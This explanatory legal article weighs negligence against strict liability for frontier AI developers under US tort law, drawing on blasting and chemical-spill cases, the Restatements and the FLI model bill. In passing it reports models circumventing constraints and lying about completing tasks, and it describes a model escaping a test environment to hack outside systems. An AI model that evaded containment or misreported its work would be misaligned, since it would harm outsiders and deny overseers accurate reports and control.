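# Negligence or Strict Liability for Frontier AI Developers under US Tort Law

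## How US tort law decides who pays for an accident

In the United States, a company whose activity injures other people may have to pay under one of two rules. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Legal scholars disagree about which rule should govern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who gives negligence a qualified defence, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these companies today. Ramakrishnan also observes that scholars who want a stricter rule for AI seem to outnumber those who do not.

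### Judge-made law and new technology

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to a person or to property. Tort law provides remedies for such harms, usually money. It is mostly state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains, and mostly common law, meaning that judges developed many of its principles case by case. Legislatures have since added statutes. The fifty states therefore have closely related bodies of tort law that can differ on important points, and a cyberattack with victims in many states could lead to suits under several of them at once. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warned developers of this in a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, reported in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024). They added that outcomes are hard to predict when the technology is new, because lay juries apply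 broad standards such as "reasonable care" to particular facts.

Tort law covers new technologies without new legislation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) attributes this to everyone's general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Plaintiffs have already begun to sue AI companies in tort. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's alleged harm to a teenager, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases.

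Congress can displace state tort law if it has a constitutional basis, and state legislatures can amend their own states' tort law. California amended its law in 2025 to bar defendants from pleading as a defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

Suing a software company has nonetheless been hard. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a commentary wary of extending liability to AI, gives two reasons: most tort liability applies to harm in the physical world, and lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a software developer should meet. The first reason matters less once a model can wreck machinery or computers, but a court applying negligence to a frontier developer still has to decide what a careful developer would have done.

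When judges face a question that their own state's courts have never answered, they often consult a Restatement, a summary of common-law rules. Restatements are published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and "Second" or "Third" in a title marks successive versions. Courts often follow a Restatement but need not. For example, the notes to Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, report no Illinois case on whether trespassers can benefit from strict liability for dangerous activities, and refer judges to a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which intentional and negligent trespassers cannot.

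In October 2024, the American Law Institute's Council approved a project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to find principles grounded in existing tort doctrine for assigning responsibility for harm from AI systems. The participants include Ramakrishnan and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and X.ai.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence plaintiff must ordinarily prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and injury.

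Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff some care. In cases of physical harm, the general duty of care usually satisfies this element, but judges sometimes use it to keep a whole class of claims away from juries. For example, courts have held that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers hold valid driving licences, even though some unlicensed buyers will foreseeably drive badly (Restatement (Third) comment, quoted in Ramakrishnan).

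Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. Much risky conduct is not a breach, because only "objectively unreasonable risk-taking" is negligent, according to the policy group Fathom. Courts consider what others in the industry do, so a developer that skips a safety test most of its competitors run gives the plaintiff strong evidence of breach. Violating a safety statute can be even stronger evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts tend to treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

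Causation has two parts. The plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the breach led to the injury directly enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Lawyers call the second part proximate cause, and it typically excludes injuries the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated. The last element, injury, means a kind of harm the law recognises, such as a broken leg or a burnt-out electrical transformer.

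Strict liability removes breach from this list, but the plaintiff must still prove the other elements. A torts textbook, CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, gives these as action, causation and harm. The Illinois instruction makes a person who carries on an ultrahazardous activity, such as blasting, liable for the injury or damage it proximately causes "regardless of the amount of care used". Instead of arguing about carelessness, the parties may argue about whether the activity belongs in a strict-liability category. One such category is what lawyers now call abnormally dangerous activities, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes as unusual activities that create a high risk of harm even when people carry them out with reasonable care. Courts have their own tests for which activities qualify, and nobody yet knows whether frontier AI development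 would meet them.

Removing breach also changes what the plaintiff has to prove about causation. California's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires the jury to find that the defendant's negligence, not just its activity, was a substantial factor in the harm. Under the Illinois instruction on ultrahazardous activities, the activity itself must cause the harm. Suppose a demolition firm carelessly fails to post a lookout, and its explosion cracks a neighbour's foundations. The negligence claim fails because a lookout could not have prevented the crack, but the strict-liability claim succeeds because the explosion caused it.

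If the same firm had taken every sensible precaution, it would again owe the neighbour nothing under negligence but the full cost of repair under strict liability. The risk that remains after reasonable care is called the residual risk, and the two rules differ in practice mainly in who bears it. A defendant whose carelessness caused the damage must pay under both rules.

### What the plaintiff can recover

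A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which aim to restore the plaintiff's position before the injury. For example, a defendant who causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. These damages can also cover losses that are harder to price, such as pain and suffering. In exceptional cases, a court also awards punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. The Congressional Research Service notes that punitive damages require particularly egregious behaviour and that constitutional and statutory limits may cap them. A plaintiff who wants punitive damages therefore has reason to present evidence of bad conduct even in a strict-liability suit, where compensation does not depend on it.

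Under the economic-loss rule, courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm, such as lost revenue, when the plaintiff has suffered no injury to person or property. The rule has exceptions and varies between states, but it matters a good deal for AI because much of the harm a model can do is financial. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a customer. A human seller who did this would be liable for fraud. Under existing negligence doctrine, the developer would not be liable because it owes no duty of care against that kind of loss, and the customer could not sue the model because it is not a legal person.

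### Where a frontier developer can create risk

Risk begins in training, which produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many repetitions. Engineers do not choose them individually and cannot reliably tell from them what the model will do. Training can also produce bad behavior. Companies have told METR, an independent evaluator, that they saw models circumvent constraints and lie about having completed tasks. Internal use, including testing, adds risk because developers run their strongest models inside the company to speed up AI research and to check other models, so a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Storage is a risk too, because weights are files, and an employee or a foreign government that steals them has the model.

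Releasing a model adds the risk of misuse, meaning harm caused by someone who deliberately uses the model for a wrongful purpose. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests through a website or a programming interface, so they can watch for suspicious requests, check identities and cut people off. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can copy, run and alter the model. A user with modest technical skill can then remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see this happen or recall the model. Open-weight release also has benefits. For example, it lets outside researchers study the model's inner workings, which access through the developer's servers rarely permits.

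### Two invented examples

In the misuse example, a developer releases a model, and someone uses it to attack a power company, damaging its equipment at a cost of $2 billion. The user is the obvious wrongdoer but is unlikely to have $2 billion, so the power company sues the developer.

The first difficulty for a negligence claim is that someone else chose to do the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend under which third-party misuse blocks liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly warned about cyberattacks, so it would be hard to call such an attack unforeseeable. However, some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states may split over AI in the same way. If the claim goes ahead, the outcome depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. This could include testing whether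 the model could help with such attacks, installing safeguards that were reasonable by industry standards, and perhaps giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could repair their systems first, as Anthropic did with a powerful model in 2026. A developer that took none of these precautions faces a serious risk of liability if the power company can show that they would have stopped the attack. If the developer took them all and the attacker got around the safeguards in a way no one had thought of, it will probably owe nothing, and the power company or its insurer will bear the $2 billion loss.

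Under strict liability, the developer could not avoid paying compensation by showing that it had taken precautions. The power company would still have to persuade a court that strict liability covers harm a criminal deliberately caused with a model the developer had already released. Courts usually decline to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. The economic-loss rule limits who else can sue in negligence. A factory that lost a week's production in the blackout but suffered no physical damage would often recover nothing, however careless the developer had been.

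In the escape example, a model gets out of a developer's internal test environment and damages an outsider's computer systems. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test and hacked into another company's database. In the example, nobody has misused or bought the model, so the special rules for sellers of defective products fit badly. The outsider may never have dealt with the developer.

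Whether the developer was negligent here depends on how it contained the model. A jury would ask whether the test machines were connected to the internet, whether anyone was monitoring the model, and whether earlier tests had given warning of what it might do. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's defences. They think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions. But if the containment was as good as any in the industry and the model got through a flaw that no expert knew about, the outsider's negligence claim would probably fail because the developer did not breach its duty of care. The claim could fail even against a careless developer, if the jury is convinced that the model would have broken through proper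 containment too. Neither argument would help the developer under strict liability, where the outsider would need to show only that the test caused the damage and that testing such a model is the kind of activity the rule covers.

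## When the law calls an activity abnormally dangerous

The rule on abnormally dangerous activities comes from the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them, and in 1860 the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless. An appeal court still held him liable in 1866, reasoning that a person who collects on his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril. The House of Lords affirmed the decision in 1868, and Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

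### American courts and the blasting cases

In the 1870s, courts in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected the English rule in *Rylands*. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), New York's highest court refused to apply it to a paper mill whose steam boiler had exploded and crashed through a neighbour's buildings. *Just Strict Liability*, an article that defends strict liability as a matter of justice between individuals, attributes the nineteenth-century turn to negligence partly to judges' worry that a stricter rule would hold back industry.

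Explosives were the main exception. In 1849, the same New York court had held a canal company liable, without proof of carelessness, when its blasting threw earth and stones at a house and knocked down part of the chimney. In 1880 it did the same to the owner of a gunpowder store that blew up. Then in 1893, in *Booth v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburg Railroad*, the court limited strict liability for blasting to cases where the blast threw debris onto the neighbour's land. A neighbour whose house was only shaken had to prove negligence. New York kept this distinction for the next 76 years.

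The court abandoned this distinction in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. Contractors digging a tunnel had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage. The owners of the garage and of a car inside it sued without trying to show that the contractors had been careless. Most other states already held blasters strictly liable, and Chief Judge Stanley Fuld saw no reason for New York to differ. Fuld wrote that the court in *Booth* had treated the case as a dispute over whether a landowner could blast at all, when the real question was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage". The contractors' expert had blamed poor maintenance for the damage, however, and the court sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the evidence on causation.

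### The tests in the Restatements

The first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, stated a general rule for "ultrahazardous" activities, meaning uncommon activities with a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate. The Restatement (Second) changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Its section 519 makes anyone who carries on such an activity strictly liable for the resulting harm to other people or their property. Section 520, published in 1977, gives courts six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

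- (a) whether the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to others;
- (b) how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- (d) how far the activity falls outside common usage;
- (e) whether the location is unsuitable for it;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh the factors together, and a plaintiff does not need all six. vLex's *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016), part of a reference work on tort law, reports that many courts find factor (c) decisive. It cites a 2005 case about emissions from an industrial facility, in which a federal judge in Nebraska found nothing in the record to show that due care could not have reduced the emissions or made them safe.

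Factor (f) has caused the most argument, because it lets a judge keep the negligence rule for a dangerous activity that the community values. The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, drops it. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not an activity of common usage. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, welcomed the change and called the older six-factor test "spongy and indeterminate". *Just Strict Liability* describes the change as one of language rather than substance.

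A classroom problem in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* illustrates the first condition. A farmer burns off the straw on 50 acres after taking every sensible precaution, but about one in ten such fires escapes anyway and usually does substantial damage next door, so the residual risk is highly significant. If only one fire in a million escaped when farmers were careful, the condition would be much harder to meet, however many fires escaped because farmers were careless.

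The second condition excludes driving because a large part of the community drives, even though driving kills many people. Simons quotes the Third Restatement's explanation that drivers impose these risks on one another, so no group bears them for another group's benefit. An activity can also count as common when only a few companies engage in it. The Third Restatement's commentary gives the example of electricity wires and gas mains, which reach most buildings in a community. The economist Shavell (2024) calls the requirement "a serious mistake of policy" because it exempts every common dangerous activity from strict liability.

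Most states still follow the Second Restatement. Maine, one of the last states to accept strict liability for blasting, adopted sections 519 and 520 in 2009, although the American Law Institute had already drafted their replacement.

In most states, the judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, as the Second Restatement recommends, and the jury decides what the activity caused and how much the plaintiff lost. A few courts, including Arkansas's, have treated the classification as a question of fact. Who decides matters because a judge's ruling covers a type of activity and can bind later defendants, whereas a negligence verdict settles only whether one defendant was careless on one occasion.

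### The leaking tank car: *Indiana Harbor*

The best-known application of the six factors is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1990 under Illinois law. In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics and synthetic fibres, is flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic. The car was bound for another Cyanamid plant in New Jersey and passed through a yard just south of Chicago, where the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, a small switching line, moved cars from one carrier's trains to another's.

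A few hours after the car arrived, workers saw fluid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. They needed two hours to stop the leak. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people from nearby homes, and a state agency ordered the railroad to decontaminate the site, which cost it $981,022.75. The railroad sued Cyanamid for that sum, alleging both that Cyanamid had maintained the car negligently and that shipping acrylonitrile in bulk through metropolitan Chicago was abnormally dangerous.

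In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, the trial judge, Moran (1987), ruled for the railroad on strict liability. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, explains that Moran gave most weight to the location, since a spill beside houses does much more harm than the same spill in open country. Cyanamid argued that shipping acrylonitrile was common because it happened almost daily. Moran answered that common usage depends on how many people take part in an activity, and very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile.

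The appeals court reversed this decision in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, who began with factor (c). Negligence is the ordinary rule, and courts need not replace it when people can avoid a type of accident by being careful. Strict liability is useful for accidents that care cannot prevent but that a company could avoid by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. Posner's model was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd of would-be rescuers trampled the crop. The balloonist had to pay, although nobody at the time could land a balloon precisely.

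The tank car was different because care would have prevented the leak, since acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained valve. Someone had been careless, whether the car's owner, or Cyanamid, or the carrier that brought the car north, or the plaintiff, which had failed to notice the lid. Moran had found that moving large quantities of anything inevitably risks a derailment or another calamity. Posner dismissed this as a truism and asked how likely a spill was when the people handling the car took due care. On the evidence, that danger was negligible.

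Posner also rejected the argument that the chemical was in the wrong place. American railways run through hubs in cities, and a detour around them could make an accident more likely by lengthening the journey or using poorer track. The railroad's argument was also too broad. Acrylonitrile ranked fifty-third in hazard among the 125 hazardous materials that railways carried in the largest volumes, and the railroad's lawyer conceded that the trial court's reasoning would make shippers strictly liable for all 52 materials ranked above it.

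Posner also faulted the railroad's choice of defendant, because Cyanamid had made and shipped the chemical but the activity in question was transporting it. He wrote that abnormal dangerousness is a property "not of substances, but of activities". A manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands, even if the danger is foreseeable. The court sent the case back for trial on the negligence claim.

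The opinion has been very influential and has serious critics. Sykes considers the result sensible but blames section 520 for the weaknesses in the reasoning. Sykes suggests a simpler ground for the result, which is that the railroad was taking part in the same activity as Cyanamid and had assumed the risk. In *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*, Bogus (2023) argues that Posner's reasoning is deeply flawed and has made courts too reluctant to call anything abnormally dangerous. According to Simons, the drafters of the Third Restatement objected that Posner left out every ethical argument for strict liability.

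### The gasoline truck: *Siegler*

In November 1967 a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of gasoline came loose from its truck in Olympia, Washington, broke through a fence and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, who was seventeen, drove into the spilled fuel and died in the fire. The jury found for the trucking company, which had presented evidence that it regularly serviced and inspected the trailer and that the springs had broken from a stress no inspection could have predicted.

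In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the Washington Supreme Court reversed, held the company strictly liable, and left a new jury to decide only the amount of damages. Justice Hale wrote that a careful hauler cannot guard against hidden defects in the truck or the road, or against other drivers' negligence, and that thousands of gallons of gasoline make the consequences disastrous. He compared the load to the reservoir in *Rylands*, but added that a gasoline fire, unlike escaping water, will probably destroy the evidence of whether anyone was careless.

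In *Indiana Harbor*, Posner gave three reasons why *Siegler* did not help the railroad. The leak near Chicago had destroyed no evidence, and the defendant in *Siegler* had transported the gasoline rather than made it. Highways are also so hazardous that a gasoline truck might blow up even if its driver did everything right, and the railroad had not shown that a tank car of acrylonitrile was similarly dangerous when handled carefully. This last difference seems the most important, because Carol House died even though the trucking company had convinced a jury that it was careful.

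### What courts have accepted and refused

Blasting in built-up areas accounts for the largest group of successful claims. Courts have also imposed strict liability for storing explosives near other people's property and for storing dangerous chemicals, including in Louisiana and New Jersey. Maryland's highest court applied the rule to commercially stored gasoline that had contaminated groundwater. Courts disagree about transport. One federal court, applying Iowa law, held a railway strictly liable for carrying propane, while a Georgia court refused to impose strict liability on facts like those of *Indiana Harbor*.

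Washington's courts have been cautious both before and after *Siegler*. In 1971 they refused to apply the rule to a burst water main that had damaged a telephone company's cables, because such pipes are common, belong underground and had never broken except in an earthquake. In 1984 they refused again for underground natural gas pipes, which they considered less dangerous than gasoline trucks. *Just Strict Liability* quotes a leading Restatement drafter's view that very few activities have qualified under the Second Restatement and that the Third is unlikely to change this.

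Plaintiffs have had especially little success against companies that sell dangerous products. In *City of Bloomington v. Westinghouse* (1989), a federal appeals court refused to hold Monsanto strictly liable for making toxic chemicals that a customer's factory had let into the city's sewers, because the customer, not Monsanto, controlled the waste.

The gun cases follow the same reasoning. In the 1980s, shooting victims argued that selling handguns to the public was abnormally dangerous because some buyers would certainly use them to kill. A federal appeals court applying Illinois law rejected this argument in *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), reasoning that the danger came from using the guns, not from selling them. Maryland's highest court rejected it a year later in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries*, adding that the doctrine concerned dangers connected with owning or occupying land,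 a restriction that Washington had dropped in *Siegler*. Since 2005, a federal statute has blocked most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products, so courts have had few chances to reconsider.

### Limits on liability

Even when an activity is abnormally dangerous, section 519 limits strict liability to the kind of harm whose possibility makes it so. Simons quotes the Second Restatement's illustration from the parallel rule on wild animals. The keeper of a tame bear is liable without fault if it mauls someone. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, and a careful motorist runs into it, the keeper is liable only for negligence, because bears are not dangerous as obstacles. Washington's Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), where vibrations from distant blasting had frightened mother mink into killing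 their young. The mink farmer could not recover under strict liability because people fear blasting for the flying rock and shaken buildings it can cause. Section 524A of the Second Restatement makes a similar exception for harm that occurs only because the plaintiff's own activity is abnormally sensitive.

The plaintiff's own behaviour can reduce or bar recovery. Under section 523, a plaintiff who knowingly accepts the risk recovers nothing. Ordinary carelessness by the plaintiff is no defence under section 524, but the Third Restatement reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of responsibility.

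Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, the defendant remains strictly liable even if the harm came about through another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct that nobody could have expected. Justice Rosellini, who joined the majority in *Siegler*, wanted a narrower rule and would have excused the trucking company if a negligent driver had hit the truck.

Section 522 does not mention deliberate wrongdoing, so courts have had to decide whether a criminal's act relieves the defendant of liability. Some have held that it does not. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves set off explosives stored near Anchorage to conceal their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable for the damage. It reasoned that thieves destroy evidence often enough that such an explosion is not surprising.

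The Third Restatement makes other people's conduct relevant earlier, when the judge classifies the activity. Its first condition concerns the risk that remains when "all actors" take reasonable care, including the defendant, customers and bystanders. A danger that arises only when someone else misbehaves therefore does not count. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* quotes the official commentary, which treats blasting as the model case partly because it causes harm "essentially on its own", without the victim or anyone else contributing meaningfully. Stored explosives can also go off without a crime, while a handgun in a shop is much less likely to hurt anyone until a buyer misuses it.

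## The case for strict liability

Some legal scholars would put frontier AI in the same category as blasting because they think it stays dangerous even when developers are careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made this argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil has since revised the paper as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. Weil also wrote another manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, in July 2026.

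### Weil's argument

Weil argues that developers spend too little on protecting people who are not their customers. When a developer sells access to a model, the developer and its customer share the benefits, but the model may injure people who had no part in the sale. The price does not reflect the danger to them, a cost that economists call a negative externality. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil points out that customers have some protection because they can complain or move to a competitor. A stranger whose computers the model damages has no such leverage.

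The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes it pay. Economists often recommend a tax on greenhouse gases because they can estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide but can hardly ever trace a particular flood to a particular power station. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that a tax on AI risk, by contrast, would be hard to set because nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds, but that when a model causes harm, the victims can often trace it to that model and its developer.

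This supports some kind of liability, but not necessarily strict liability, since negligence also makes companies pay for part of the harm they cause. The case for strict liability also depends on the claim that current science cannot remove the risk. Weil writes that engineers know how to run a nuclear power station safely, but nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability. No regulator could write rules to guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Noema*, he imagines a model that could help someone shut down a city's power grid. Even if its developer installed the best existing safeguards, the model might still be unsafe to release, and the responsible course might be to wait for better ones.

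In Weil's view, negligence law gives the developer little reason to wait. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, not whether the journey was worth the danger to pedestrians. Weil expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer followed established safety practices. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the 2024 paper, adds that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that declining to build or release the model does not count as one.

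The *Noema* essay, written before GPT-5's release, gives an example in which OpenAI does all the standard safety training and testing on the model, but a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses it to run an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This is a prediction about how courts would rule, and some juries might well think it careless to release a model whose safeguards its own engineers expected to fail. If Weil is right, though, the victims of the scam would bear the loss.

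Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate victims however many standard tests it had run. It would therefore have a reason to look for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, and to delay the release if it could not find any. Weil, responding to the more modest view of tort law held by van der Merwe and colleagues, says they accept that only strict liability rewards developers for going beyond established practice. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of a release causing human extinction should wait six months for better tools for understanding the model. Ordinary compensation could not create that incentive, since nobody would be left to sue, so Weil would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe.

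Weil also argues that strict liability has the advantage of not requiring people to agree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator must estimate the danger before writing a rule, and if the estimate is wrong, the rule may be far too strict or far too lax. Under strict liability, the amount developers pay depends on how much harm their models actually do. But developers still have to predict their own liability, and a company that badly underestimates the danger will not slow down. Weil accepts this, and wants legislatures to require liability insurance so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has a say.

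Weil also accepts that tort law cannot reach some harms. Nobody could bring a tort suit over AI-generated election misinformation. If Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI rushes out an unsafe model to stay ahead, people injured by OpenAI's model could not plausibly sue Meta. Developers would also still do too little safety research, because their competitors benefit from it without paying. He would deal with these problems through subsidies, prizes and some direct regulation, as long as the regulation did not displace tort claims.

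Weil argues that strict liability would hold back useful technology only where the expected harm approaches the benefits, and that governments can subsidise benefits that developers cannot charge for.

### Henson on medical algorithms and Porcaro on hacking

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), Renee Henson of the University of Missouri School of Law examines what people use AI for and does not limit her analysis to the most advanced models. She applies the Restatement (Second)'s six factors to a predictive tool that uses patient data to decide who should receive extra medical care. The tool favoured White patients over Black patients, and Henson concludes that it may qualify as abnormally dangerous. She would apply strict liability only when the tool's use is abnormally dangerous and the injury is to a person, land or personal property.

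Henson favors strict liability mainly because AI is unpredictable. A negligence plaintiff has to show that the defendant should have foreseen the danger, which is difficult when the system's own creators do not know how it reaches its conclusions. She would therefore revise the six-factor test to account for harms that nobody can foresee even with reasonable care, and drop two factors, common usage and unsuitable location. Dropping common usage would greatly widen the test, because a tool that every hospital in the country relied on could then qualify.

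Henson and Weil also want different things from liability. Henson wants victims compensated quickly while the industry continues to grow. Her model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which nuclear operators buy insurance, share the cost of a larger accident up to a limit, and give up their usual defences after a serious one. Weil rejects this model for AI. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but he wants to prevent catastrophes, and a cap would relieve developers of responsibility for the worst of them.

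It is also unclear how often a frontier developer would pay under Henson's approach. If the dangerous activity is selecting patients with an algorithm, the reasoning in *Indiana Harbor* suggests that the defendant should be the healthcare provider that selects them, not the software supplier.

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School addresses the frontier companies more directly in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), written in late July after news that an OpenAI model had broken into outside computer systems during a test. Porcaro relies on developers' own account of their models to argue that some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever the developer does. The models are rapidly getting better at exploiting security flaws, partly because developers train them on such tasks, and the safeguards are bound to be imperfect.

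This does not quite satisfy the common-law test, which, under Posner's reasoning in *Indiana Harbor*, depends on how likely an accident is when people take due care. Porcaro's main example is little evidence of how much risk would remain with safeguards in place, because by Porcaro's own description OpenAI tested the model with few of them.

Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the host is the developer. But an open-weight model may run on a cloud company's servers or the user's own computer, and the developer that published the weights might then owe nothing. Porcaro concedes that the proposal "isn't a slam-dunk" in court, because judges have traditionally applied strict liability to risks of physical injury and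 property damage, while most hacking causes financial loss or exposes data.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the most exact proposal in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill, meaning a draft for state legislatures to adopt. It applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. These companies would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

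- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.

The bill adds together the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause over twelve months, so a hundred separate deaths linked to a chatbot could in principle qualify.

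Under the bill, the developer in the earlier misuse example would have to pay for the power company's $2 billion loss even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, as long as the power company could show that the model caused the damage. The bill does not specify when a criminal's own choice breaks the chain of causation, but Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, so the institute evidently means to cover misuse. The developer also could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

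If several frontier developers contributed to the same model, for example because one trained it and another added capabilities, each would be liable to the victims for the whole amount, and a developer that paid could recover a share from the others. Cloud providers, ordinary users, universities and smaller companies that adapt the model would be exempt from the new liability, although victims could still sue them under existing law. The institute thus exempts the users, and most of the hosts, whom Porcaro would make liable. It argues that frontier developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can do little to test or repair the model. The bill would make such contracts unenforceable.

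A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or altered version. Open-weight developers could argue in court that a harm was not foreseeable, but this may not help them much, since they know that users can remove the safeguards.

The bill departs from the common law by making liability depend on how bad the outcome was. The common-law test concerns the risk of the activity, so a blaster is strictly liable even for cracking a single foundation. Under the bill, a developer whose model caused $900 million of property damage, without meeting any of the other thresholds, would owe nothing, while a developer whose model caused $1.1 billion of damage would owe all of it. The institute's summary describes frontier development as ultrahazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm, but the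 bill itself declares the activity abnormally dangerous in every case and then limits strict liability to catastrophic harm. Because the bill also leaves common-law claims intact, the victim of a smaller accident might cite that declaration and ask a judge to apply the ordinary common-law rule.

### Which harms the rule should cover

The broadest version of strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm that AI causes. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from July 2026, takes roughly this position in response to the OpenAI intrusion. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the Future of Life Institute once asked the European Commission for strict liability for harm from all high-risk and general-purpose AI systems.

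Ramakrishnan shows how far such a rule would reach with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack, breaks into someone's cryptocurrency wallet and steals the contents. The theft would not have happened without the model, so a fully general rule would make its developer liable. Ramakrishnan expects virtually all courts to reject this result, and adds that few advocates of strict liability apart from Weil and Henson have addressed misuse.

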